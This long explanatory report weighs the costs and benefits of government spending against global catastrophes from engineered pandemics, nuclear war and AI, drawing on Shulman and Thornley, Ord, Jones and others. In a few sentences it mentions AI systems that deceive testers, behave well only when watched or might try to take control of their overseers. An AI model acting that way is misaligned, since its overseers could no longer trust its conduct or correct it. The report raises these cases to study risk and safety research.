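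Even the cautious forecasts for AGI put more of the risk in the near future than a constant rate would. Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it arrives this century, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. The chance of AGI by 2039 is then 20%. If Ord's 20% chance of catastrophe given AGI still applies, and the catastrophe follows soon after AGI, the risk from AI by 2039 is 4%. At a constant rate, the risk over the same thirteen years would be 1.4%. Someone who shares Hassabis's expectation and accepts Ord's 20% should put most of that risk within the next decade.

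People alive today lose much more from an early catastrophe than from a late one. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over a century, a person with forty years to live faces about a 4% risk, and a catastrophe in that time would take twenty of those years on average. The expected loss is about 0.8 years of life. If the same 10% risk falls within the next five years, the person faces all of it, and the expected loss is about 3.8 years, between four and five times as much. The change of date makes almost no difference to someone who gives equal weight to all future generations.

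Short timelines also leave less time to reduce the risk. Forecasters on the institute's panel who disagreed about nearly everything else agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because policy and society have less time to adapt. So although shorter timelines raise the stakes for people alive today, they may also reduce how much risk each dollar removes.

### Reasons to distrust the numbers

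Estimates of extinction risk from biological weapons rely to differing degrees on past events and on judgement. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) compares several methods. One is a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes, where the median estimate was a 2% chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100. Another extrapolates from past chemical and biological terrorism, in which attacks become about a third as common with each tenfold rise in deaths. If that pattern held at every scale, about one attack in 70,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. With one attack a year, and a guess that a tenth of such disasters would end in extinction, the risk is 0.014% per century, less than a hundredth of the survey's figure.

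The last step in that calculation hardly matters for people alive today. Without it, the estimated risk per century is about 0.14% from terrorism and, by the same method, about 0.05% from biological warfare. Ord's 3% is still about fifteen times as large as the two together. Millett and Snyder-Beattie rightly point out that extrapolation leaves out what worries people most, that technology may soon let many more people make advanced weapons. Most of the 3% is therefore a judgement about the future that no record of past attacks can confirm.

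The evidence is even thinner for AI, and Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), an explainer from the news site Axios, says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. It adds that insiders who quote a "p(doom)", their personal probability of disaster, don't all mean the same disaster.

Survey answers also shift with the wording. Grace and colleagues asked one group of researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances of any kind, and the median answer was 5%. They asked another group about the same outcome caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI, and the median was 10%. The second scenario can't be more likely than the first, because failure to control AI is only one way AI advances could lead to that outcome. Both groups were large and randomly chosen. The same researchers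 cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the question's format. The graduates gave far lower numbers after seeing example odds of other unlikely events.

The estimates also depend on who answers. Only 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience, asked a slightly altered version of the first question, gave a median answer in the 40–60% range. These people had chosen to attend an event on the subject. The later date and different answer options may explain some of the gap with the researchers' 5%, but self-selection probably explains a lot of it.

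Experts' views of AI risk could be biased in either direction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned. They might worry more if they read the arguments, or people who already worry may be more likely to read them. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

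The philosopher David Thorstad doubts both the size of the risk and the value of the work donors fund to reduce it. In *David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, he praised effective altruism's early work on global health for its strong evidence and complained that the movement abandoned that standard when it turned to existential risk. He made an exception for pandemic prevention, where he thinks effective altruists were right before COVID-19 and are right again now. That exception fits the evidence, since researchers can study a long record of past pandemics but no past AI takeovers.

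Shulman and Thornley reply that their estimates need not be accurate, because it is often enough for the risk to exceed some low value. How low that value can be depends on what money can achieve. Their package has to cut the risk by the tenth of a percentage point that they assume, which is about a twentieth of the risk if the risk is 1.85% a decade, but three-quarters of it if the risk is 0.13%, the superforecasters' figure for extinction. The superforecasters' figure for 5 billion deaths would lie between that and the 1.2% they give for the death of a tenth of humanity. The reply therefore works well against a critic who thinks the risk is half as large as claimed, but a critic who thinks it is a tenth as large can accept it only if safety programmes are very effective.

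The case for spending is stronger for pandemics than for AI. Outbreaks about as damaging as COVID-19 have occurred roughly once a century, so a programme that pays for itself by preventing them can be justified without forecasting an unprecedented event. There is no comparable historical record to support spending on AI risk.

### Programmes with a known price

The search for dangerous asteroids is the nearest thing to a finished programme against a global catastrophe. In 1998 NASA set out, at the urging of Congress, to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than one kilometre, and in 2011 it announced that it had done so. The US National Research Council's 2010 report *Defending Planet Earth* put the cost of searching at about $4 million a year, or roughly $50 million over the whole period. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the average chance of an asteroid one to ten kilometres wide hitting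 Earth at 1 in 6,000 per century, but at 1 in 120,000 for the next hundred years, given what astronomers have now found. Shulman said in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* that an asteroid on the scale of the one that killed the dinosaurs arrives about once in a million centuries.

The fall from 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 120,000 is about 0.016 percentage points, and it cost about $3 billion per point. The telescopes only showed that the known large asteroids are not on course to hit the Earth. If one had been, somebody would still have had to deflect it. The search was also unusually easy to evaluate, because astronomers can estimate how many asteroids there are, record the ones they find and calculate their orbits, and asteroids don't try to evade detection. None of this is true of a terrorist group or of an AI system that behaves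 well only when watched.

It also targeted one of the smaller dangers. The 2024 forecasts in *How likely are various precursors of existential risk* put the chance of a serious asteroid impact in the next decade at 0.02%, and the chance of a serious biological weapons disaster at 2.2%, about a hundred times as high.

Biological protection costs far more. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use a World Bank estimate that $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year would bring the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards and prevent at least 20% of pandemics. They put the cost over a century at about $250 billion. For extinction risk, they assume a relative reduction of only 1%, because anyone who designed a pathogen to kill everybody would design it to defeat ordinary medicine. The 1% is a deliberately cautious guess and isn't based on a study.

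The effect of spending $250 billion then depends on how large the risk is. If the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics is 2% per century, spending $250 billion to remove 1% of that risk lowers it by 0.02 percentage points, at a cost of $12.5 trillion per point. That is less than the $16.5 trillion that a one-point cut is worth to Americans at $5 million per life, though many of the people protected over a century would be born later. With the risk estimate extrapolated from terrorism, the cost is about $1,800 trillion per point, which no government would pay to reduce extinction risk.

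Millett and Snyder-Beattie also calculated the cost of saving a year of life for policymakers who care mainly about the near term, discounting future life-years at 5% a year. With the survey's estimates of risk, the cost is between $1,300 and $52,000, below the $100,000 that they treat as a reasonable price in rich countries. With the extrapolations from terrorism and war, it is between $190,000 and $500,000. These results differ only in the assumed size of the risk. All of them leave out the benefit of stopping ordinary epidemics, which better health systems would also do and which might justify the spending by itself.

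Some measures look much cheaper. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, one of the two, later told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that governments should stockpile reusable respirators. If the price fell to $10 and each lasted twenty years, they would cost 50 cents per person per year. Covering every American would cost about $165 million a year, less than 2% of what he says the country spends on missile defence. Laboratories can measure how well a respirator filters air, but it is much harder to estimate how much a stockpile lowers the chance that a pandemic kills billions, because that depends on whether people receive the masks in time and wear them, and on whether essential services keep running.

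### What governments spend now

The US government expected to spend almost $13 billion on health security in 2017, according to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who knew of no quantitative assessment of how much this had reduced the chance of biological attacks or pandemics. Spending on international control was far smaller. The office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, while its counterpart for chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million. After COVID-19, the Biden administration asked Congress for $88.2 billion over five years to prepare for pandemics and other biological threats.

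Spending on AI safety is harder to add up, because companies do much of the work and publish no separate figure for it. Shulman and Thornley describe $20 million in grants from the US National Science Foundation as a promising step. They would spend up to $10 billion on AI safety and governance over a decade. The upper limit works out to $1 billion a year, fifty times the foundation's grants even if those were annual. Private donors have moved faster. Pierson and Gibert report that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, raised its grants for reducing global catastrophic risks by 700% between 2019 and 2022.

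The itemised costs of Shulman and Thornley's package add up to about $320 billion, of which about $300 billion is for biological threats. AI accounts for more than half of the risk in their calculation but receives about 3% of the money. Ord's estimate of a 3% risk from engineered pandemics over a century comes to about 0.3 percentage points per decade at a constant rate. To achieve the package's whole reduction of 0.1 points, the biological programmes would have to remove a third of that risk. The share would be somewhat smaller if the risk included pandemics that kill billions without ending civilization. If the biological programmes fall short, much of the reduction has to come from the $10 billion for AI, where the evidence about results is weakest.

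### Whether more money makes AI safer

In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 70% of AI researchers wanted society to give safety work higher priority than it has now. But 57% thought that the central problem, getting an advanced AI to do what people want when its instructions don't quite capture it, is harder than other problems in the field. They generally did not think it was more valuable to work on today. Support for more safety work also doesn't show how much good another billion dollars would do.

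*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports estimates from 272 other experts of how much action could reduce 24 kinds of AI risk. With business as usual, they thought that 18 of the 24 had a more than 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe by 2030. With "pragmatic mitigations" in place, only five did, including dangerous AI capabilities and attacks with weapons or through computer networks. The drop is encouraging, but a catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far below the scale of a global catastrophe. Counting the risks above 10% also doesn't show how much each one fell, since a drop from 11% to 9% changes the count and a drop from 40% to 15% doesn't. The experts also didn't say what the mitigations would cost.

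The most direct recent evidence that money can buy safety research comes from automation. Until recently, donors who wanted more research on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had to find more researchers, who were scarce. If AI systems can do the work, donors can buy it as computing time. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues set AI agents to work on ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods outperformed the ideas of 28 experienced researchers.

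For a well-characterized failure, an AI agent can try hundreds of remedies and keep the one with the best score. The main limit of this approach is that nobody has such a score for whether a future system, more capable than its overseers, would try to take control. Someone therefore has to judge which research on that question is worth pursuing, and AI does this badly. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), models were asked to choose the better of two safety proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. In November Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models, and two scored near chance and one below it.

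Extra money can now buy much more progress on failures that researchers already know how to measure. That progress may be very valuable, because a deceptive model is dangerous at any scale. It could lower the chance of a catastrophe by a hundredth of a percentage point or by several points, depending on how much of the danger comes from such failures, and no experiment has tested this.

Spending could also do harm. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that lobbying over existential risk from AI had produced a backlash against AI regulation in general, and that governments had therefore failed to act on fraud and deepfake pornography. He gave the defeat of a California bill as an example. One failed bill is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but estimates of what spending would achieve should include the possibility of harm. Efforts to change nuclear policy could also do harm, and Shulman and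 Thornley concede that experts disagree about the likely effects of the measures they recommend.

### Why the last dollar buys less than the first

A sensible government pays for the cheapest reductions in risk first, so each additional sum should reduce risk by less. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 1% and every $100 billion removes half of what is left. The first $100 billion cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, the second by 0.25 and the fourth by about 0.06. The average cost over the whole $400 billion is about $430 billion per point, but the last $100 billion reduces risk at a cost of $1.6 trillion per point. A budget can therefore pass a cost-benefit test as a whole even if the last part of it would not pass on its own.

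How quickly returns fall depends on how much time is available as well as how much is spent. A vaccine programme can run several trials at once, but each trial still takes months. If powerful AI is three years away, ten times the budget won't produce ten times as many trained researchers before it arrives, which is one reason automated research could matter so much. Returns can also rise at first. For example, giving respirators to all of a city's power workers may keep the power on when giving them to half might not.

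Millett and Snyder-Beattie think cheap opportunities probably remain, because governments may have neglected unlikely but extreme dangers. The tiny budget for the biological weapons treaty makes this plausible. But neglect shows only that few people have looked for good projects, and while some neglected problems are cheap to solve, others are neglected because nobody knows how to start.

The reduction in risk per dollar has the least evidence behind it of any input to the formula. The value of a statistical life rests on hundreds of studies of choices and stated preferences. Estimates of the risk are poor, but they come from thousands of people, some with track records. There are only assumptions, such as Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 1%, about how much spending would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe. Jones assumes a range from almost no effect to almost complete success.

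Counting catastrophes is not a practical way to confirm that a programme has reduced the risk. If it lowered the risk from 1.85% to 1.75% per decade, a researcher would need to observe hundreds of thousands of decades with the programme and as many without it. The only practical evidence is indirect, such as the number of outbreaks contained early or how often an AI system deceives its testers, and someone has to judge how closely these are connected to the disaster itself. Millett and Snyder-Beattie recommend paying for better assessments of the risk before committing large sums on such unreliable evidence. That research would cost little compared with the programmes it might redirect, but with AI the answers could come too late to use.

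## The cost-benefit test for a single government

Because there is so little evidence on how much spending reduces risk, Shulman and Thornley assume a reduction they consider low, 0.1 percentage points over a decade, and ask whether it would justify spending $400 billion, the upper limit on their package's cost. They value the reduction the same way the Department of Transportation values safer roads.

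### From a tenth of a point to $517 billion

If a global catastrophe happens, an American's chance of dying in it is at least 5/9, so cutting the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves about 181,500 lives in expectation. The department's guidance for 2021 put the VSL between about $7 million and $16.5 million, with $11.8 million as the main figure. Shulman and Thornley use the bottom of the range, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion.

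They then discount at 7% a year, the highest rate in the federal guidance, and assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and the whole benefit arrives at the end of the tenth year. This roughly halves the benefit, to $646 billion. The timing assumption is harsh, since a government would pay for most of these programmes year by year and a catastrophe could come in the third year as easily as in the tenth. If costs and benefits were both spread evenly over the decade, discounting would shrink them equally, and the benefit would be 3.2 times the cost instead of 1.6 times.

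Some of the $646 billion benefit would go to people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley calculate from population projections and life expectancies that Americans alive in 2025 would receive about 80% of the years of life saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035. Their share is worth $517 billion, which is still more than the cost. Each American would pay about $1,200 for safety worth a little under $1,600.

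The 80% is also a cautious choice. Children born during the decade will be only about a tenth of the population in 2035, but they will have the most years ahead of them, so they account for a larger share of the years of life lost than of the deaths. The VSL counts every death equally regardless of age, so deducting a tenth would fit the rest of the calculation better and leave about $580 billion.

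Shulman and Thornley also give less cautious versions. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction than 0.1, and this alone puts the benefit at more than five times the cost. Also using the department's main VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3% raises the ratio above 20. Most of that rise comes from the larger reduction, which is the input with the least evidence behind it. It multiplies the benefit by five, while the new VSL and discount rate together multiply it by about two and a half.

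A cut of 0.5 points would also remove more than a quarter of the 1.85% risk that they estimate for the decade. Even if the biological programmes removed all 0.3 points that Ord's figure implies for engineered pandemics, the nuclear and AI measures would have to remove the other 0.2. Preventing pandemics that kill billions without ending civilization could add to the biological share, but 0.5 points is still an ambitious target for ten years.

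### How large a cut would repay the cost

Shulman and Thornley support the 0.1-point figure with a thought experiment. They imagine a huge set of worlds like ours in 2025 that differ in everything people are uncertain about. If the evidence gives an event a 55% chance, it happens in 55% of the worlds. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in every 1,000 worlds, and they call this a low bar.

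The thought experiment makes the number easier to picture but adds no evidence for it, because "one world in 1,000" is another way of writing 0.1 percentage points. Their risk estimate implies a catastrophe in 18 or 19 of every 1,000 worlds, and the package has to prevent one of those catastrophes.

The calculated benefit depends on the size of the risk reduction, not on the total risk. If the total risk were twice as high, the benefit would still be $646 billion unless the assumed reduction of 0.1 points were also raised. Estimates of total risk set a ceiling on the reduction and help a reader judge whether 0.1 points is believable.

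On the cautious inputs, the package pays for itself if it reduces the risk by at least about 0.06 points, or 0.08 if only living Americans count. The table gives this break-even figure for several sets of inputs, with the cost fixed at $400 billion.

| Value placed on lives | Discount rate | Who counts | Benefit of a 0.1-point cut | Break-even cut (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million per life | 7% | All Americans | $646 billion | 0.06 |
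| $7 million per life | 7% | Americans now living | $517 billion | 0.08 |
| $14.2 million per life (current official figure) | 7% | Americans now living | $1.06 trillion | 0.04 |
| $11.8 million per life | 3% | All Americans | $1.61 trillion | 0.025 |
| $100,000 per QALY | 7% | All Americans | $412 billion | 0.10 |
| $100,000 per QALY | 7% | Americans now living | $330 billion | 0.12 |
| $50,000 per QALY | 7% | All Americans | $206 billion | 0.19 |

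With the most cautious inputs for the value of a statistical life (VSL), the package fails the cost-benefit test if its true effect is a quarter smaller than Shulman and Thornley assume. With the VSL the department now uses, the package would pass even if it had less than half the assumed effect.

When Shulman and Thornley posted a draft on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023, Ord wrote that officials usually disapprove of a cost-benefit analysis in which a speculative estimate drives a large spending decision. Thornley agreed that firmer estimates should be a high priority, but pointed out that a speculative estimate, if unbiased, is as likely to be too low as too high. This estimate may be biased, however, because people who think safety programmes work well are more likely to design such packages than people who think they achieve little. An independent estimate of the programmes' effect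 might well be lower.

### Counting years of life

Three rows of the table use QALYs instead of the VSL. A catastrophe that killed every American would destroy about 14.6 billion years of life, or 44 years per person. At $100,000 a year, an average life is worth $4.4 million, well below the $7 million at the bottom of the department's range. The benefit falls to $412 billion, so the package only just passes at a cost of $400 billion. If only living Americans count, it fails at that cost, though it would still pass at the itemised cost of about $320 billion.

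At $50,000 per QALY, a threshold American researchers have often cited, the benefit is about half the cost. Shulman and Thornley answer that this threshold has no particular moral or economic significance. It became prominent in the mid-1990s, and nobody has adjusted it since. Allowing for inflation and income growth would raise it above $100,000. They believe many of the individual measures would pass even at $50,000, but they don't say which.

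Their QALY calculation discounts for the ten years before the catastrophe but gives full weight to every year of life after it, which raises the estimated benefit. A year in 2075 counts as much as one in 2036. Health economists normally discount those later years too, often at about 3%. At 3% throughout, the benefit at $100,000 per QALY would be something like $300 billion, and the package as a whole would fail the cost-benefit test. The VSL needs no such correction, because what people choose to pay for safety already reflects how much their later years matter to them now.

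The case for the whole package therefore depends on using the standard of transport and environmental regulators rather than that of health services. An American official has good grounds to do so, since the package is more like road safety spending than hospital spending. But an official who must fund it from a fixed health budget would be right to require more benefit for the money.

### What the $400 billion would buy

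Shulman and Thornley reach $400 billion by rounding up an itemised total of $319.6 billion, 94% of which is for biological measures. More than half of the total is the Biden administration's five-year request for pandemic preparedness and biodefence, which they double to cover ten years. The request covers work such as better protective equipment and prototype vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause pandemics. The other large item is a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network that would test rivers and wastewater for genetic material that is becoming more common, and might detect a new pathogen before doctors notice an outbreak. It would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run.

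The nuclear measures are mostly decisions and negotiations, such as taking missiles off hair-trigger alert, keeping AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons, and bringing the nuclear test ban treaty into force. The AI money would fund research on alignment, on how neural networks work internally, and on rules for developing AI. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for each area without itemising the spending.

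A single total doesn't show how differently the items might perform. The next table shows how much each item must reduce the risk to repay its own cost, using the cautious inputs and counting only living Americans. The last column compares that reduction with the risk per decade implied by Ord's estimate for the relevant danger.

| Item | Cost over ten years | Break-even cut (points) | Share of that danger's risk |
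|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic preparedness and biodefence | $176.4 billion | 0.034 | 11% |
| Nucleic Acid Observatory | $122.4 billion | 0.024 | 8% |
| Larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion | 0.00015 | 0.05% |
| Nuclear measures | Up to $10 billion | 0.002 | 0.4% |
| AI safety and governance | Up to $10 billion | 0.002 | 0.2% |

The AI spending would justify its cost if it removed about 1/500 of the AI risk. If it removed a tenth of that risk, it would account for the whole 0.1-point reduction, and the package would pass even if the other $310 billion achieved nothing. A government that looked only at the total might then spend $300 billion on biological programmes that contributed nothing. Counting pandemics from which humanity recovers would lower the share of risk that the biological programmes must remove to justify their cost, but that share would still be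 higher than for AI.

Ord made a related objection in the discussion of the 2023 draft. He argued that since the package as a whole only just passes, its least effective parts probably fail, and a government should judge each part separately. He expected the package America could justify by ordinary cost-benefit analysis to be "notably more modest" than the one proposed.

Thornley accepted that a more detailed analysis would have to deal with this, but replied that the inputs were very cautious and that with more reasonable ones each measure would plausibly pass by itself. He then drafted a passage with less conservative ratios, and the figures above 5 and above 20 now appear in the chapter. Oxford University Press published the chapter in September 2025 in *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Jacob Barrett, Hilary Greaves and David Thorstad.

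Thornley's reply is convincing for the cheap items, which need to achieve so little that even a sceptic about AI risk could support them. The case for the observatory is less clear. With a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, it would still have to remove about 3% of the risk from engineered pandemics. Early detection might do that, but Shulman and Thornley give no separate estimate of its effect.

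Whether a measure passes the cost-benefit test also depends on what the government has already funded. Shulman and Thornley illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak ends in existential catastrophe. The risk is then 1%. Safer laboratory research would halve the first chance, and an observatory would halve the second. Either measure alone cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, but whichever comes second cuts it by only 0.25 points, because the first has already halved the risk. Together they cut it by 0.75 points, so testing them separately and adding the results would overstate the benefit as a full point.

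### Pandemics the size of Covid

The biological programmes also have a justification that doesn't depend on global catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year (0.002 × $16 trillion), and the programmes cost about $30 billion a year. If pandemics this bad come about once a century, the yearly chance is 1%, so the programmes would have to prevent about one in five of them to achieve that reduction.

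The difference between $30 billion and $32 billion is small, but the estimate of the damage is probably too low. Cutler and Summers made that estimate in October 2020, when they expected 625,000 American deaths. Confirmed deaths have since passed 1.2 million. At $7 million each, the additional deaths would add about $4 trillion to the loss, and the programmes would need to prevent only about 15% of such pandemics.

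Shulman and Thornley think a one-fifth reduction "seems easily achievable". The World Bank estimate that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used gives this claim some support, but it is for a worldwide programme costing at most $3.4 billion a year, about a ninth as much as the American biological items. If the cheaper programme can achieve a reduction that large, a government should probably fund it first and ask what the remaining $27 billion a year would add.

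If the biological programmes pass on this basis, only the $20 billion for nuclear and AI measures would have to be justified by a lower risk of global catastrophe. On the cautious inputs, counting only living Americans, a cut of 0.004 percentage points would be enough, which is one-twenty-fifth of the 0.1 points that Shulman and Thornley assume for the whole package. An official who distrusts their 0.1-point figure could still support everything on the list, provided that the pandemic programmes work about as well against an ordinary pandemic as Shulman and Thornley expect.

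The main calculation leaves out several other benefits. It gives no value to saving foreign lives or to preventing disasters that kill fewer than 5 billion people. It also doesn't account for how unpleasant a death is. The EPA and the British Treasury have both recommended a higher value for preventing deaths from cancer than for preventing accidental deaths, because dying of cancer is usually more unpleasant. Shulman and Thornley suggest that the same reasoning applies to starvation in a nuclear winter or death in an engineered pandemic.

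### Why a government may leave a good bargain unbought

Congress has not funded the package, which needs explaining if it is such good value for Americans. Budgets have grown far more slowly than the Biden administration requested. A pandemic preparedness bill proposed in 2022 contained only about $2 billion in new money for preventing future pandemics. A larger spending bill originally included $2.7 billion for the same purpose, but legislators dropped that money when they turned the bill into the Inflation Reduction Act.

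Shulman and Thornley put much of the blame on a collective-action problem, in which everyone would gain from a joint effort but each person gains more by leaving it to others. Suppose a volunteer spends a year campaigning and raises the chance that Congress funds the package by 1 in 10,000. On the cautious figures, the package is worth $246 billion more than it costs, so the campaign is worth about $25 million to Americans as a group. The volunteer's own share is about seven cents, so almost no citizen has a self-interested reason to work for the package, even though it is in nearly every citizen's interest.

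Politicians have a similar problem. They have to raise taxes or cut other programmes now, and if the package works, voters will see nothing happen. Few voters know much about the risks, so campaigning on them is unlikely to win votes. Ord added that cost-benefit analysis may sway civil servants on routine decisions but bores many voters and repels others, even when the policy would benefit them.

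Individuals may also undervalue the package. Growiec and Prettner point out that people can easily dismiss a risk as speculative when it has never materialised, however large it is. Extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Even people who accept the danger may be too impatient to pay. At the 33% average yearly discount rate found in the review of experiments, the $1.27 trillion benefit shrinks to about $73 billion after ten years, less than a fifth of the cost. The review also found that people are less patient about health than about money.

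Shulman and Thornley claim that even entirely self-interested Americans should want the package. This holds at the 3% or 7% discount rates that the government uses, but not for someone who really discounts their own survival at 33%. Few people are that impatient in all their decisions, though, and someone who was would hardly save for retirement.

Shulman and Thornley believe these obstacles can be overcome if people willing to make sacrifices for others draw public attention to the danger. They cite a bill that a Senate committee approved in 2022, which would require the president to set up a committee on global catastrophic risks and send Congress a detailed assessment. But an assessment costs little, and legislators who support one may still refuse to fund what it recommends.

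### Projects too expensive for one country

Countries face the same temptation to leave the work to others. A lower risk of catastrophe protects everyone in the world, but a cost-benefit test that counts only a country's own citizens leaves out most of the people protected. Large, rich countries are the most likely to pass the test alone. Ord observed that Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States and values a life about a fifth as highly, so its ratio of benefits to costs would be about twenty-five times worse. For Britain, a 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk is worth about $100 billion even before discounting, a quarter of the cost of the package. A British observatory would be smaller and cheaper than an American one, but a vaccine costs as much to develop for 70 million people as for 330 million.

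Shulman and Thornley use a hypothetical project that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points to show what cooperation could add. On the cautious inputs, the cut is worth $646 billion to Americans, so the United States would refuse to pay for it alone. But the European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia and South Korea, with about 760 million people between them, could join in. If they value a life at $3 million, a little more than Britain does, the cut is worth about as much to them as to the United States, and almost $1.3 trillion to all the partners together. If the United States pays half the cost and the others share the rest, each side comes out about $146 billion ahead.

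Each partner would still do better if the others went ahead without it. In this example, Canada's benefit is about $35 billion, and its share of the cost, in proportion to its benefit, would be about $27 billion. Joining would leave it about $8 billion better off, but staying out would leave it about $35 billion better off if the project still went ahead. If enough countries stayed out for this reason, the project would collapse and they would all lose its benefits.

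Ord warned that international agreements are notoriously hard to reach, even when every party would gain. Thornley pointed to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which committed countries to phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, cost-benefit analysis had suggested that the United States should act even if nobody else did, and that it would gain still more if others joined. Shulman and Thornley's package is similar, because the United States can justify it alone. The $1 trillion project is more like replacing fossil fuels, which they describe as too expensive for any country to undertake for its own benefit alone. The Montreal Protocol's success is therefore a weaker reason for optimism about that project than about the package.

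AI safety belongs partly to each category. The United States can fund research by itself, and $10 billion of research would be worthwhile even if it achieved very little. Getting countries to restrict dangerous AI is harder. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that countries gain when others restrict it but want to keep their own advantage in developing it, and that an agreement achieves little if the next administration abandons it. Companies face a similar problem, because one company's strong security gives limited protection if a competitor releases a system that criminals can exploit. The $10 billion may therefore buy less safety than it would if every developer had to use the results.

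## How much of national income a self-interested society would spend

Shulman and Thornley ask whether a given budget is worth its cost, while Jones asks how large the budget should be. In his model, a society of self-interested people chooses what share of its income to spend each year on reducing the risk of extinction by AI. On his central assumptions, the share is 15.8% of GDP for ten years, or about $4.6 trillion a year, which is more than a hundred times the yearly cost of Shulman and Thornley's package.

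### The trade-off in words and symbols

The model represents the whole population as one person, who spends part of their income on safety and consumes the rest. At the end of the period, this person either dies in an extinction event or lives out their remaining years free of this danger. Each dollar spent on safety slightly reduces present consumption and slightly raises the chance of survival. The person should keep spending on safety until the last dollar reduces present well-being by as much as it raises expected future well-being.

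In symbols, *y* is income, *x* is spending on safety, and consumption *c* is what remains. The well-being from consumption is u(c), the chance of extinction is δ(x), and βV is the present value of life after the danger has passed. The person chooses *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

At the best choice, the gain from one more dollar of safety equals its cost, which gives the first-order condition:

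u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

On the left is the well-being lost by consuming one dollar less. On the right is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life it protects. Jones rearranges this to find the share of income, *s*, that goes to safety:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness here is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is a multiple of one year's consumption, about 180 if a life is worth $10 million and the average American consumes $56,000 a year.

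Jones then puts in numbers that he considers low. He supposes that 1% more spending lowers the risk by at least 0.01% of its current level, for example from 1% to 0.9999%. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, a society should spend about 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP. In his January 2025 draft, he called this "likely optimal", but by March he had softened it to "could be optimal". In July, he reached the same 1.8% with an effectiveness of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1%. He could make one guess ten times larger and the other ten times smaller because neither is based on a measurement.

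### The parameters and the results

To go beyond this rough calculation, Jones has to specify how the risk falls as spending grows. He assumes that no amount of money can remove one part of the risk, and that each further dollar removes the same proportion of whatever is left of the other part:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × e^(−αx)

The constant α sets how quickly risk falls as spending rises. Jones derives it from ξ, the share of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate.

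| Parameter | Central value | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| δ₀, risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| φ, share of that risk that money could ever remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| ξ, share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| T, years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |
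| θ, how fast extra consumption loses its value | 2 | fixed |
| Discount factor per year | 0.99 | fixed |
| Value placed on future generations | 0 | fixed |

With θ at 2, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone who consumes twice as much. With these values of φ and ξ, spending a year's entire GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, as Jones said in a talk in August 2025.

The next table shows how the best budget changes when one assumption changes at a time. The last column, which is not part of Jones's results, is total spending per person over the whole period divided by the fall in the risk of death, assuming GDP of $85,000 per person.

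| Assumption | Best share of GDP, each year | Risk that remains | Spending per expected death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central values | 15.8% | 0.67% | $40 million |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% | $64 million |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | $25 million |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% | $75 million |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% | $83 million |
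| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of it | 12.5% | 0.57% | $25 million |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% | $32 million |
| Risk arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% | $32 million |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% | $46 million |
| Modest concern for one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% | $58 million |

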